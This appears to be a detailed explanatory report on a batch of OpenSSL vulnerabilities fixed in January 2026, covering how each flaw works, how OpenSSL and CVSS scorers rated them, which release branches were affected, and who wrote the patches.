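The TLS standard requires servers to ignore cipher numbers they do not recognise, so that new ciphers can come into use before every server supports them. An ordinary client could therefore crash a vulnerable server by offering a cipher newer than the server's copy of OpenSSL. An attacker could do so deliberately by connecting and offering an unknown number, and would not need a password or certificate, because the callback runs before the server has identified the client.

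Few applications meet the conditions, however. The application must use OpenSSL's own QUIC implementation and register a callback that calls `SSL_CIPHER_find()` on the ciphers the client offers. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-15468* describes this combination as uncommon. Node.js never calls the function. Ordinary HTTPS connections over TLS do not use the faulty QUIC lookup, even if the application calls the function.

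*openssl CVE 2025 15468.patch* (Kubec, 2026) adds two lines between the steps. If the search finds no cipher, the lookup now returns NULL to the application, which has to handle it.

### Why the same check was missing in several files

The three type confusions are in separate source files but have a common cause. The developers of BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, point out in *OpenSSL have published a security advisory* (2026) that all code that reads an ASN1_TYPE value has to check the tag first. Many parts of the library use this structure, so adding the check to the timestamp code does not protect the PKCS#12 or PKCS#7 code. In a language such as Rust, the usual equivalent of a tagged union makes the programmer handle the type before using the value.

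Some OpenSSL functions do include the check. One of them, `ASN1_TYPE_get_octetstring()`, copies out a string of bytes and returns -1 if the value has a different type. The vulnerable code read the union directly rather than calling such a function. Replacing the structure with a safer one would be difficult because it is part of OpenSSL's public API and other companies' programs may use it. The structure is also old. Schwarze and Henson trace the functions that create and free it to SSLeay 0.5.1, a release of OpenSSL's predecessor.

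Developers can search for the pattern once they know about it, as Beck did. BoringSSL still uses ASN1_TYPE, so its developers checked every use in their library after the January advisory and found no type confusion. Their task was smaller than OpenSSL's because they had removed the timestamp and PKCS#7 modules and written their own, minimal PKCS#12 code.

Missing NULL checks are harder to eliminate, because almost any optional part of a file can be absent. LibreSSL's developers fixed "various NULL dereferences" in their PKCS#12 code in January 2024, according to OpenBSD's change log. They later had to add a NULL check to their version of the function behind CVE-2025-69421 and a type check to their PKCS#12 parsing.

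OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 1.0.2* (2026) lists four more such errors from after the January release, three from April and one from June. In each, the code used part of a file or message without checking that it was there. Three involve encrypted CMS messages, and the fourth involves a list of revoked certificates. OpenSSL credits eight people, including an AISLE researcher, with finding one of the CMS flaws, CVE-2026-28389, so it was probably not hard to find for someone looking for it.

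### What a crash costs

When a desktop program crashes, the user usually loses some unsaved work at most. A crash in a command-line tool matters even less, since the tool would have rejected the file anyway.

A server may handle thousands of connections in one process, and a crash ends all of them. Many servers limit the damage by dividing connections among several processes and restarting any that fail, though this does not stop a repeated attack. A mail gateway that keeps unprocessed messages in a queue may restart, read the same malformed message and crash again, without further action by the attacker, until an administrator removes the message.

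How serious a crash seems therefore depends on the program one has in mind. Public CVE records include CVSS scores, which rate severity from 0 to 10 by a standard formula. MITRE's *NULL Pointer Dereference in PKCS12_item_decrypt_d2i_ex function* (2026) gives CVE-2025-69421 a 7.5, on the assumption that an attacker can reach the program over a network without anyone's help. MITRE's *Missing ASN1_TYPE validation in PKCS#12 parsing* (2026) gives its flaw only a 5.5, on the assumption that a user has to open the file locally. Yet both flaws crash a program that opens a malformed PKCS#12 file, and in Node.js both are reachable through the same option. For either flaw, 7.5 is the better score if the program is a website that accepts certificate uploads from customers, and 5.5 if it is a desktop program.

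## Three flaws that leave data unprotected or exhaust memory

The last three flaws corrupt no memory. Two leave data unprotected while OpenSSL reports success, and the third can exhaust a machine's memory.

Missing protection is harder to detect automatically than a bad memory access. C code is commonly tested by fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on millions of altered inputs and watches for a crash. A signature that covers only part of a file causes no crash, so a test has to check for the correct result, for example by changing the last byte of a large signed file and confirming that verification fails. Static analysis examines code without running it. AISLE, which sells an alternative, argues that traditional static analysis "struggles with complex logic errors". These two errors are not very complex, but the faulty lines are valid C, so a tool can detect the mistake only if it has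 some description of what the function should do.

### CVE-2025-15469: signatures that cover only the first 16 MB

The `openssl dgst` command calculates a file's hash and can sign a file or verify a signature. A software publisher might use it to sign a disk image so customers can check that nobody has altered their download.

With an algorithm such as RSA, the command signs a hash of the file. It reads the file piece by piece, updates the hash and discards each piece before reading the next. This method, called streaming, needs no more memory for a 100 GB file than for a small one.

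Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, does not fit this pattern. Signing with it requires two passes over the whole message, and the second pass needs a value from the first, so a program can't discard each piece as it goes. OpenSSL therefore treats Ed25519 as a one-shot algorithm, which means the calling program has to supply the complete message in a single call. It does the same for Ed448, a relative with longer keys, and ML-DSA, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. AISLE's summary of the flaw mentions only ML-DSA, but all three are affected.

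For these algorithms, `openssl dgst` loads the file into memory before signing it, up to a limit of 16 MB (16,777,216 bytes). According to NetBSD's *openssl-dgst(1)*, a copy of the manual from before the fix, anything larger causes an error. The command instead stopped reading at the limit and signed what it had read. The function that read the file returned only the number of bytes loaded, so the calling code could not distinguish the first 16 MB of a longer file from a complete 16 MB file.

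Suppose a publisher signs a 20 MB file with an affected version, so the signature covers only the first 16 MB. An intruder on the download server then replaces the last 4 MB. A customer checks the file with an affected version of the same command, which also reads only the first 16 MB. Those bytes have not changed, so the command prints "Verified OK". It would print the same if the intruder had added data to the end of the file.

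If the customer's software instead calls the OpenSSL library directly and gives it all 20 MB, the library rejects the file, because the signature is valid for a 16 MB message and not a 20 MB one. It rejects even an unaltered file, so a publisher whose customers use such software would probably hear about the problem quickly. Mráz therefore sees the main risk in workflows that use the affected command for both signing and verifying. An organisation's internal scripts are a likely example, since the same people often write both steps. The check also fails if the library signs the full file and the affected command verifies it, so that mismatch is harmless.

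OpenSSL's *CVE-2025-15469* (2026), the flaw's CVE record, classifies it as improper verification of a cryptographic signature, although the signing side has the same error.

*Report truncation in oneshot `openssl dgst -sign`* (Dukhovni, 2026) changes the function that reads the file. The function now reports success or failure separately from the length and treats a file over the limit as a failure, so the command stops with the message "Read error" instead of producing a signature. The patch adds 50 lines and removes 50, partly because `openssl pkeyutl`, another command-line tool that uses the function, had to change too.

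The 16 MB limit remains, according to OpenSSL's current manual, so anyone who needs a one-shot signature on a larger file has to use another tool. The update also does not repair old signatures. A signature that an affected version made for a 20 MB file still covers only 16 MB, and the patched command cannot check it because the file is too large. The publisher has to sign the file again by another method.

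### CVE-2025-69418: the last bytes of an OCB message

The AES cipher encrypts data in blocks of exactly 16 bytes. To encrypt anything longer, a program needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying the cipher to one block after another. Like AES-GCM, OCB (Offset Codebook) mode encrypts a message and produces a tag for detecting changes.

OCB combines each block of the message with an offset, a 16-byte value that changes from block to block. Comments in OpenSSL's *ocb128.c*, the source file that contains the flaw, give the rule, which in simplified notation is:

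```
C = O xor AES(P xor O)
```

P is a block of the original message, O is the offset and C is the encrypted block. Xor compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Because the offset changes, identical blocks look different after encryption. OCB also combines all the original blocks into a 16-byte checksum, again with xor, and encrypts the checksum together with the last offset to make the tag. If someone alters the encrypted message, the recipient gets a different checksum and the tag does not match.

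Most messages do not divide evenly into 16-byte blocks. To encrypt the 1 to 15 bytes left over, OCB first encrypts an offset, which produces 16 unpredictable bytes called a pad. It then combines the leftover bytes with the same number of bytes from the pad. It also includes the leftover bytes in the checksum.

OpenSSL processes the full blocks first and then the leftover bytes, using one pointer for its position in the input and another for the output. The ordinary code handles one block at a time and moves both pointers forward by 16 bytes after each. Many processors have built-in instructions for AES, such as AES-NI on Intel and AMD chips, and on these OpenSSL passes all the full blocks to a faster routine in a single call. The vulnerable code did not move the pointers after that call, so they were still at the start of the message when OpenSSL processed the leftover bytes.

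A 37-byte message has two full blocks and five leftover bytes. The fast routine encrypts bytes 1 to 32 correctly. The next step should process bytes 33 to 37, but it processes bytes 1 to 5 again and writes the result over the first five bytes of the encrypted message. The function leaves bytes 33 to 37 unencrypted and omits them from the tag calculation, but still reports success.

The last five bytes of the output depend on how the program uses its buffers. Some programs encrypt a message in place, overwriting the original in the same buffer. The last five bytes of the original then stay there unencrypted, and the program may send them over a network. If the program uses a separate output buffer, OpenSSL never writes to its last five bytes, so they keep whatever was there before.

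Mráz warns in the advisory that an attacker could also change the leftover bytes without detection, since the tag does not cover them. Judging by the code, this would rarely help an attacker. The overwritten bytes at the start damage the first encrypted block, so the recipient's tag check should fail even on an unaltered message. A developer who encrypted and decrypted a single 37-byte message would probably notice the failure. The exposed text is the more realistic danger, because a program may send the message before anyone tries to decrypt it.

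The error can occur only when a message is longer than 16 bytes and its length is not a multiple of 16. A message of 32 or 48 bytes has nothing left over, and OpenSSL does not use the fast routine for a message shorter than 16 bytes because it has no full block.

Most programs are also safe because they encrypt through EVP, OpenSSL's general interface to its ciphers. The EVP code for OCB passes the full blocks and the leftover bytes to the low-level functions in separate calls. The second call starts at the leftover bytes, so it is unaffected by the first call leaving its pointers in the wrong place. TLS connections are unaffected because TLS does not use OCB. The flaw affects only programs that call `CRYPTO_ocb128_encrypt()` or `CRYPTO_ocb128_decrypt()` directly and pass a message of an affected length in a single call, on a system where OpenSSL uses the faster routine.

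*Fix OCB AES-NI/HW stream path unauthenticated/unencrypted trailing bytes* (Pocs, 2026) corrects the error. After the fast routine finishes, the new code moves both pointers forward by 16 bytes for each full block. The patch makes the same change to decryption, which had the same error.

### CVE-2025-66199: memory for compressed certificates

When a browser connects to a website, the server sends its certificate, usually with one or more others that link it to an authority the browser trusts. This chain often makes up most of the data in the opening exchange, or handshake, according to Ghedini and Vasiliev's *TLS Certificate Compression*. That internet standard allows the chain to be compressed with zlib, brotli or zstd in TLS 1.3 and later.

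A compressed certificate message contains an identifier for the compression algorithm, the length of the certificate chain after decompression, and the compressed data. The recipient can use the stated length to allocate a buffer of the right size and to reject an excessive length before doing any work. OpenSSL allocated the buffer without checking whether the length was excessive.

OpenSSL already had a suitable limit, `max_cert_list`. Its default is 100 kB, which *SSL_CTX_set_max_cert_list* describes as sufficient for usual certificate chains, since a typical certificate is 1 to 2 kB. The limit is meant to stop a faulty or malicious peer (the program at the other end of the connection) from making the buffer grow indefinitely. OpenSSL applied it to uncompressed certificates but not to the stated length of compressed ones, although the standard requires the same limit for both.

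The length field can specify a size just under 16 MiB. Mráz puts the possible allocation at about 22 MiB, and the difference is probably spare room that OpenSSL adds when it enlarges a buffer. The attacker can trigger this allocation by sending far less data. The handshake fails after OpenSSL allocates the memory and tries to decompress the message.

As in the two stack overflows, the code trusted a length from an outsider. Here, though, OpenSSL makes the buffer as large as the stated length, so the data does not overwrite anything. But many such connections can use up memory, slowing the machine or making programs fail.

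If 100 connections are at this stage at once, they use 100 × 22 MiB = 2,200 MiB, or a little over 2 GiB, enough to exhaust a small virtual server. At the default limit, their certificates would need about 10 MB in total. The larger figure is a worst case because it requires all 100 buffers to exist at once. A server that processes handshakes one after another would use less.

#### Which programs are exposed

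The attack works only if whoever compiled the target's copy of OpenSSL included certificate compression and at least one of the three algorithms. Debian's packages already had zlib and zstd in September 2024, according to *Should OpenSSL/ libssl3 depend on brotli?* (Sebastian, 2024), which asked other Debian developers whether to add brotli as well. An attacker can choose any algorithm that the target accepts.

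The target must also have advertised support for compressed certificates to its peer. OpenSSL does this automatically in TLS 1.3 unless the application turns it off.

Only the side that receives a certificate is at risk. In an ordinary HTTPS connection this is the client, so a malicious server could attack its visitors. Someone browsing a few websites would barely notice 22 MiB, but it could matter to a program that opens thousands of outgoing connections, such as a web crawler.

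Visitors can attack a server this way only if it requests certificates from them, which an ordinary web server does not do. Servers request them in mutual TLS, where both sides identify themselves with certificates. Mutual TLS is common between a company's internal services. An attacker does not need a valid certificate, because OpenSSL allocates the memory before it can examine the certificate in the message.

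Some programs already had certificate compression turned off when AISLE reported the flaw in November 2025. In *SSL*, Kandaurov (2025) disabled it by default in nginx, a widely used web server, because it could waste processor time and memory in typical use. Versions of nginx with that change are exposed only if an administrator has turned compression back on.

#### The setting and the patch

Developers who cannot update immediately can set `SSL_OP_NO_RX_CERTIFICATE_COMPRESSION` ("RX" means receive). OpenSSL's *SSL_CTX_set_options* says that a program with this option stops offering to accept compressed certificates and rejects any that arrive. Certificates then arrive uncompressed, so the handshake is slightly larger and the usual 100 kB limit applies. The similar "TX" option only stops a program from sending compressed certificates, so it does not protect against this flaw.

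*Check the received uncompressed certificate length to prevent excessive pre-decompression allocation* (Ustinov, 2026) adds six lines, based on a proposal from Tomas Dulka and Stanislav Fort of AISLE. OpenSSL now compares the stated uncompressed length with `max_cert_list` before it allocates memory for decompression. If the length is greater, OpenSSL ends the handshake with the same "excessive message size" error that it already used for uncompressed chains. An application that has raised the limit to accept unusually long chains can still receive them compressed.

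## How severe the flaws were judged to be

OpenSSL's ratings and the public CVSS scores rank the twelve flaws differently. Two crash bugs that OpenSSL rated Low have higher CVSS scores than the stack overflow it rated Moderate. OpenSSL's developers consider how likely real programs are to be exposed, while a CVSS base score mostly reflects how easily an attacker could exploit an exposed program and how much damage would follow.

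### OpenSSL's four levels

The level OpenSSL assigns to a flaw also determines how long the developers keep it secret and how soon they release a fix. The table summarises OpenSSL's *Security Policy* as of October 2026.

| Level | Typical flaws | Secrecy and release |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Likely to be exploitable in common configurations, for example to steal a server's private keys | Secret until a new release of all supported versions, as soon as possible |
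| High | Less risky than Critical, for example because fewer configurations are affected | Secret until a new release of all supported versions, if possible within a month |
| Moderate | Denial of service only, flaws in less common protocols, local flaws | Generally secret until the next scheduled patch release |
| Low | Flaws only in the command-line tool, denial of service in less common protocols or only in clients, attacks that need several unlikely conditions | Fixed in public, then included in the next scheduled patch release |

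OpenSSL's original severity policy had no Critical level. OpenSSL added it partly because High covered everything from denial of service upwards, as it explained in *New severity level, "Critical"* (2015). This mattered because OpenSSL's advance notices describe the flaws only by their highest severity level.

Secrecy also covers the code, which OpenSSL develops in a public repository. One user's colleague believed they had spotted a fix there, but Mráz told the user that the developers never merge fixes for flaws rated above Low before the release.

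OpenSSL has changed its security policy since January, so the definitions in the table may differ in detail from those it applied to the twelve flaws. In June, *Address some of the issues with the security policy* (Mráz, 2026) adjusted the severity levels and made OpenSSL handle Low flaws like Moderate ones by default. The July version of the policy therefore kept most Low flaws private until the next release. By October, OpenSSL had gone back to fixing them in public, with a weekly summary for users.

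By the current standard, OpenSSL was slow to release the two most serious fixes. AISLE reported CVE-2025-15467, the High-rated overflow in CMS messages, 44 days before the release. It first reported CVE-2025-11187, the Moderate-rated overflow in PKCS#12 files, 138 days before the release, although it sent a follow-up in November. The policy's general principle is that such periods should be "measured in days and weeks, not months or years".

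OpenSSL advises users to install fixes for Critical and High flaws as soon as possible and to schedule the others "without undue haste". One release fixed all twelve, so the High rating determined how soon anyone whose software decrypts CMS messages should install it. Everyone else could reasonably take longer.

### Why OpenSSL rated ten flaws Low

Mráz explains most of the ratings in the advisory. One common reason is that few programs use the affected code. He says that the timestamp protocol is not widely used and that QUIC applications rarely call the function that crashes on an unknown cipher. Programs also rarely call the low-level OCB functions directly.

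Another reason is that the input normally comes from a trusted source, as PKCS#12 files do. Mráz uses this argument for two flaws in PKCS#12 handling, the overflow CVE-2025-11187 and the type confusion CVE-2026-22795. He rated the first Moderate and the second Low, apparently because the overflow may let an attacker run code, while the type confusion only crashes the program.

The advisory gives no explicit reason for two of the Low ratings. The error in `openssl dgst`, which signs only the first 16 MB of some files, fits the policy's example of a flaw limited to the command-line tool. The rating for the excessive memory allocation with compressed certificates is harder to explain, because TLS 1.3 is so widely used. But that flaw mainly affects clients, and the policy allows a Low rating for client-side denial of service.

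Few of these arguments apply to CVE-2025-15467. Receiving encrypted messages from strangers is normal, the attacker needs no key, and the result may be remote code execution. Mráz does not explain why he rated it High rather than Critical. It was probably because the Critical rating is for flaws that affect common configurations, and decrypting CMS messages is a much less common use of OpenSSL than making TLS connections.

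### How CVSS differs

A CVSS 3.1 base score combines two terms, exploitability and impact. Exploitability depends on whether the attacker can work over a network and whether the attack requires special conditions, an account, or action by another person, such as opening a file. Impact depends on how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. The scorer picks an answer to each question from a short list, and each answer has a fixed numerical value.

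The CVSS formula doesn't account for how many programs use the vulnerable function, so a flaw in an obscure OpenSSL function can score as high as one that affects every HTTPS server. OpenSSL gives this as a reason for not using CVSS, and warns that scores from other organisations "might severely differ" from its own ratings. In the public CVE records, OpenSSL uses a word such as "High" instead of a number.

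The numerical severity scores for the OpenSSL flaws come from outside organisations such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds scores to many CVE records that lack them.

### CVE-2025-15467: from 9.8 to 8.8

CISA and Red Hat issued the 9.8 score for this flaw, though Fort's account of AISLE's findings attributes it to NIST, the US standards agency. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), a dated history of the flaw's public data, shows a 9.8 on 28 January with the severity "Important", a term from Red Hat's rating scale. The change log of NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reproduced in cvefeed.io's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), shows that CISA added its own 9.8 on 29 January.

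NIST analysed the flaw on 2 February but added only affected versions and labels for the references, not a severity score, according to the NVD's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026). Red Hat's comparison of scores also has "N/A" in the NVD column. Other organisations' scores are easy to mistake for the NVD's because the NVD displays them alongside its own.

On 19 March, CISA changed one answer, "user interaction", from none to required. The effect on the score is as follows:

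```
impact         = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44) = 5.87
exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × UI

UI = 0.85 (none):      3.89 + 5.87 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8
UI = 0.62 (required):  2.84 + 5.87 = 8.71, rounded up to 8.8
```

The three factors before UI describe an attack that works over a network and requires no special conditions or account. CISA still assumed a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the impact is the same in both cases. Scores of 9.0 and above count as Critical in CVSS, so the change also moved the flaw from Critical to High. OpenSSL rated the flaw High throughout.

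CISA's entry does not explain the change, and either answer is defensible. A mail gateway may decrypt a malicious message automatically when it arrives, but a desktop mail program may do so only after the user opens it.

The cvefeed.io page still showed the old score of 9.8 as its headline figure in late March, after CISA had withdrawn it. OSV's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, showed the newer score of 8.8 in November.

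Neither number reflects how a particular system was compiled. Red Hat gives the flaw 9.8 but rates it only Important, the second-highest of its four levels, and cites the stack protection in its packages. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) notes that compiler hardening would limit an attacker to denial of service on Ubuntu. That would mean no loss of confidentiality or integrity and a score of 6.5, but Ubuntu displays 8.8.

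### Scores for the other flaws

CVE-2026-22796, a type confusion in PKCS#7 signature verification, has a score of 5.3 in Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-22796* (2026), which does not name the scorer. The score did not come from NIST, at least while NVD's *CVE-2026-22796 Detail* had no assessment from the agency. It is probably CISA's, since Ubuntu's score for CVE-2025-15467 matches CISA's in every component.

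The table compares ten of the flaws, in order of score. It leaves out CVE-2025-69418 and CVE-2025-69419.

| Identifier | OpenSSL's rating | CVSS | Listed by | Assumed attack | Assumed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | High | 8.8 | CISA | Network, user interaction | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Low | 7.5 | CISA | Network | Denial of service |
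| CVE-2025-69421 | Low | 7.5 | CISA | Network | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-11187 | Moderate | 6.1 | CISA | Local, account and user interaction | Denial of service, low loss of confidentiality and integrity |
| CVE-2025-15468 | Low | 5.9 | CISA | Network, special conditions | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Low | 5.9 | CISA | Network, special conditions | Denial of service |
| CVE-2025-15469 | Low | 5.5 | CISA | Local, account | High loss of integrity |
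| CVE-2026-22795 | Low | 5.5 | CISA | Local, user interaction | Denial of service |
| CVE-2026-22796 | Low | 5.3 | Ubuntu | Network | Partial denial of service |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Low | 4.7 | CISA | Local, account and special conditions | Denial of service |

The scores depend heavily on the scorer's judgement. CVE-2025-69420 and CVE-2026-22796 are both type confusions that crash a program while it verifies a signed file, and both have an exploitability term of 3.89. But the scorer assumed a high loss of availability for the first, which gives an impact term of 3.60, and a low loss for the second, which gives 1.41. The advisory's descriptions of the two crashes don't explain the difference.

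The score of 6.1 for CVE-2025-11187 is surprisingly low for a stack overflow that may allow code execution. Elsewhere in the same entry, CISA lists the technical impact as "total", its category for flaws that can give an attacker full control. Rating the loss of confidentiality and integrity as high, which would be consistent with "total" impact, would raise the score to 7.3. CISA also assumed that the attacker already has an account on the machine, but someone uploading a PKCS#12 file to a website would not need one.

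OpenSSL's ratings are probably the better guide to how many programs are at risk. They are less useful to an organisation that knows it runs one of the unusual configurations. For a service that verifies timestamps from strangers, for example, a severity score of 7.5 describes the danger better than OpenSSL's "Low".

### Objections on the mailing list

On 28 January, the day after the release, Demi Marie Obenour wrote to oss-security questioning several of the ratings. Mráz replied about 15 minutes later and changed none of them.

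Obenour first doubted that programs rarely accept untrusted PKCS#12 files. Mráz agreed that some programs accept them but called this "still uncommon enough" for a Moderate rating. Neither offered figures. Obenour repeated the point for CVE-2026-22795, and Mráz did not respond to it separately.

The second objection was that a one-byte overflow like CVE-2025-69419 had been exploited before, in Chrome OS. Mráz replied that the OpenSSL flaw gives an attacker much less freedom. This is a good answer to the comparison, but it does not prove that nobody could exploit the flaw.

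Mráz justified the Low rating for CVE-2026-22796 partly by calling the PKCS#7 functions "legacy". Obenour's last objection was that EDK2 uses them. EDK2 is an open-source kit for building firmware, the software that starts a computer before the operating system loads. Mráz answered a question about whether the same flaw could leak data, but did not directly address the point about EDK2.

Obenour's remark shows that important software may still contain "legacy" functions, but it does not establish that the rating was wrong, because Obenour did not say whether an attacker could get a malformed signature to EDK2's code. Ubuntu's EDK2 packages contain their own copies of OpenSSL, and in late August 2026 Ubuntu still listed the packages in its supported releases as needing evaluation for this flaw.

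OpenSSL probably rated CVE-2026-22796 Low in January mainly because it only causes a crash. OpenSSL does not give a low rating for age alone, since it rated CVE-2026-45447 High in June, and that flaw is also in PKCS#7 signature verification but may allow remote code execution.

### How dependent projects judged their exposure

The maintainers of Node.js kept OpenSSL's ratings for the three flaws that affect their software: Moderate for CVE-2025-11187 and Low for CVE-2025-69421 and CVE-2026-22795.

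They excluded most of the other nine because Node.js never calls the affected functions. The OCB flaw does not apply because Node.js encrypts through OpenSSL's general interface, and the `openssl dgst` flaw affects only the command-line tool. The assessment covers only Node.js itself, so a developer who also uses OpenSSL through another component would have to check that component separately.

Ubuntu lists the Node.js package in one release, 22.04, as vulnerable to CVE-2025-15467, while the Node.js maintainers say the flaw affects none of their branches. Ubuntu may be judging by the copy of OpenSSL in the package rather than by the functions Node.js calls. The package may also be older than the branches the maintainers examined.

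Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, has added its products to several CVE records. For CVE-2025-15467, the products listed in the NVD include network devices and building-management software. In May 2026, Siemens listed the Linux subsystem of one of its SIMATIC industrial controllers as affected by at least four of the Low-rated flaws. One of these is CVE-2025-68160, in a line-buffering filter that few programs use. It is unclear from the entries whether the controller uses the filter or only contains a version of OpenSSL that includes it.

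### Whether anyone has exploited the flaws

CISA also records whether a flaw has no known exploitation, has public proof-of-concept code, or is being exploited in real attacks. In January it listed no exploitation for CVE-2025-15467. By 19 March it had changed the entry to proof of concept, and a day later the record for CVE-2025-11187 had the same status. CISA's entries from late January list no exploitation for the seven Low-rated flaws in the table that it scored.

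Proof-of-concept code triggers a flaw under test conditions, often only crashing a program. Counts of such code can be misleading. The cvefeed.io page reports 27 public exploits for CVE-2025-15467, but the projects it lists include a scanner that looks for malicious messages, several software packages and general collections covering hundreds of flaws. A few contain attack code, the earliest from the day after the advisory.

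In June 2026, CVE-2025-15467 was not in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, according to OpenCVE. OpenCVE also gave an estimated 2.9% chance that someone would observe exploitation activity within the following 30 days.

The entries from CISA, Red Hat and Ubuntu mention no confirmed attack using CVE-2025-15467. The most recent, Ubuntu's, dates from September 2026. Attacks may still have happened, since a victim may see only an unexplained crash and never report it.

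## Affected versions and the patches

OpenSSL maintains several versions of its library at once, and the January release updated seven of them. Version 3.6 had all twelve flaws, while version 1.0.2, which dates from 2015, had three.

### Release branches

A branch is a series of releases that starts from one version of the code and then receives mainly repairs. New features go into the next branch. According to OpenSSL's *Release Strategy* (2014), a new branch now comes out every April and October. In a version number such as 3.5.4, the first two numbers identify the branch and the third counts the repair releases. Before 3.0, OpenSSL counted repair releases with letters, as in 1.1.1w. After z, it added a second letter, as in 1.1.1ze.

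Many organisations want security fixes without new features. A company that has tested its product with OpenSSL 3.0.18 can move to 3.0.19 with little risk, because patch releases contain almost only bug fixes. Moving to 3.5 would add several years of new code. OpenSSL guarantees compatibility between all branches with the same major version number, so the product should still work, but the company would probably want to test it again.

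OpenSSL maintains long-term support (LTS) branches for at least five years. Other branches used to get two years of support, but those after 3.5 get 13 months.

### Which branches have which flaws

The table is based on the affected versions that Mráz lists in the advisory. It begins with the flaws that affect the most branches.

| Flaw | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.1.1 | 1.0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
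| CVE-2025-68160 (line-buffering filter) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVE-2025-69421 (PKCS#12 decryption) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVE-2026-22796 (PKCS#7 signatures) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CVE-2025-69418 (OCB encryption) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVE-2025-69419 (PKCS#12 friendly names) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
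| CVE-2025-69420 (timestamp responses) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVE-2026-22795 (PKCS#12 attributes) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CVE-2025-15467 (encrypted CMS messages) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVE-2025-15468 (QUIC cipher lookup) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CVE-2025-66199 (compressed certificates) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
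| CVE-2025-11187 (PKCS#12 integrity check) | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| CVE-2025-15469 (`openssl dgst`) | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Total** | **12** | **12** | **11** | **10** | **8** | **7** | **3** |

Any of the twelve flaws that affects one branch also affects every newer branch. Each new branch starts with the existing code, including any unnoticed errors, and adds features that may contain new ones. The faulty cipher lookup, for example, arrived with QUIC support in 3.2.

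The seven flaws in 1.1.1 are all rated Low, because the branch has neither of the two stack overflows. This does not make 1.1.1 safer than a current version, because the table covers only these twelve flaws and OpenSSL has published no free fixes for 1.1.1 since September 2023.

### The missing versions, 3.1 and 3.2

Mráz notes in the advisory that OpenSSL did not analyse versions 3.1 and 3.2 because it no longer supported them. Support for 3.1 ended in March 2025, according to OpenSSL's *Roadmap*. Support for 3.2 ended on 23 November 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025), two months before the January release.

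The 3.1 and 3.2 branches are almost certainly vulnerable. Eight of the flaws are in both 3.0 and 3.3, so 3.1 and 3.2 very probably have them too, including the High-rated overflow in CMS messages. Version 3.2 should also have the QUIC flaw, since Mráz traces the faulty code to that version.

Automated scanners may miss the flaws in OpenSSL 3.1 and 3.2. For the CMS flaw, OpenSSL's vulnerability list gives the affected versions as 3.0.0 to just before 3.0.19 and 3.3.0 to just before 3.3.6, with similar ranges for later branches. A scanner that only checks these ranges would not flag 3.2.6, the last release of its branch. OpenSSL has published no fixed version of 3.1 or 3.2, so users have to move to another branch.

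### The fixed releases and their support

The table shows which release fixed each branch, according to OpenSSL's announcement (2026), and when public support for that branch ends or ended.

| Branch | Fixed release | Available to | End of public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6.1 | Everyone | 1 November 2026 |
| 3.5 (LTS) | 3.5.5 | Everyone | 8 April 2030 |
| 3.4 | 3.4.4 | Everyone | 22 October 2026 |
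| 3.3 | 3.3.6 | Everyone | 9 April 2026 |
| 3.0 (LTS) | 3.0.19 | Everyone | 7 September 2026 |
| 1.1.1 (LTS) | 1.1.1ze | Premium support customers | 11 September 2023 |
| 1.0.2 (LTS) | 1.0.2zn | Premium support customers | 31 December 2019 |

OpenSSL keeps fixing old LTS branches for customers with a paid premium support contract for as long as this is commercially viable, according to endoflife.date's *OpenSSL*. People without a contract can still get fixes for 1.1.1 from some operating-system vendors, which set their own support periods, as OpenSSL (2023) noted when it ended public support.

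Some government notices covered only the public releases. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *OpenSSL security advisory (AV26-058)* (2026), published on 27 January, lists the five branches from 3.0 to 3.6, so an administrator running 1.1.1 could easily have concluded that there was nothing to fix.

As of December 2026, 3.5 is the only one of the seven branches that still receives public fixes. OpenSSL also supports two newer branches, 4.0 until May 2027 and 4.1 until November 2027. Both came out after the January fixes and should include them. The next LTS branch, 4.2, is due in April 2027.

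Anyone who installed 3.6.1 in January and has not updated since is protected against the twelve flaws but not necessarily against later ones. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenSSL* (2026), a French government notice of 2 December, covers four flaws that OpenSSL had disclosed the day before. It lists fixed versions only for 3.5, 4.0 and 4.1. Users of 3.6 now have neither a public fix nor any assurance that they don't need one, as was the case for users of 3.2 last January.

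### Who wrote the fixes

OpenSSL credits AISLE's researchers with all or part of five fixes:

- Stanislav Fort developed the fixes for the QUIC flaw (CVE-2025-15468) and the OCB flaw (CVE-2025-69418).
- Fort and Tomas Dulka developed the fix for compressed certificates (CVE-2025-66199).
- Luigino Camastra developed the fix for PKCS#12 decryption (CVE-2025-69421).
- Fort shares the credit for the line-buffering filter (CVE-2025-68160) with Neil Horman, an OpenSSL developer.

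OpenSSL's developers wrote the other seven patches, including the fixes for both flaws rated above Low. Igor Ustinov fixed the CMS overflow and Mráz fixed the PKCS#12 overflow. Bob Beck fixed all three type confusions, Viktor Dukhovni fixed `openssl dgst`, and Norbert Pocs fixed the conversion of friendly names. AISLE had sent a proposed patch with each of its reports, so the developers apparently preferred their own solutions in these cases.

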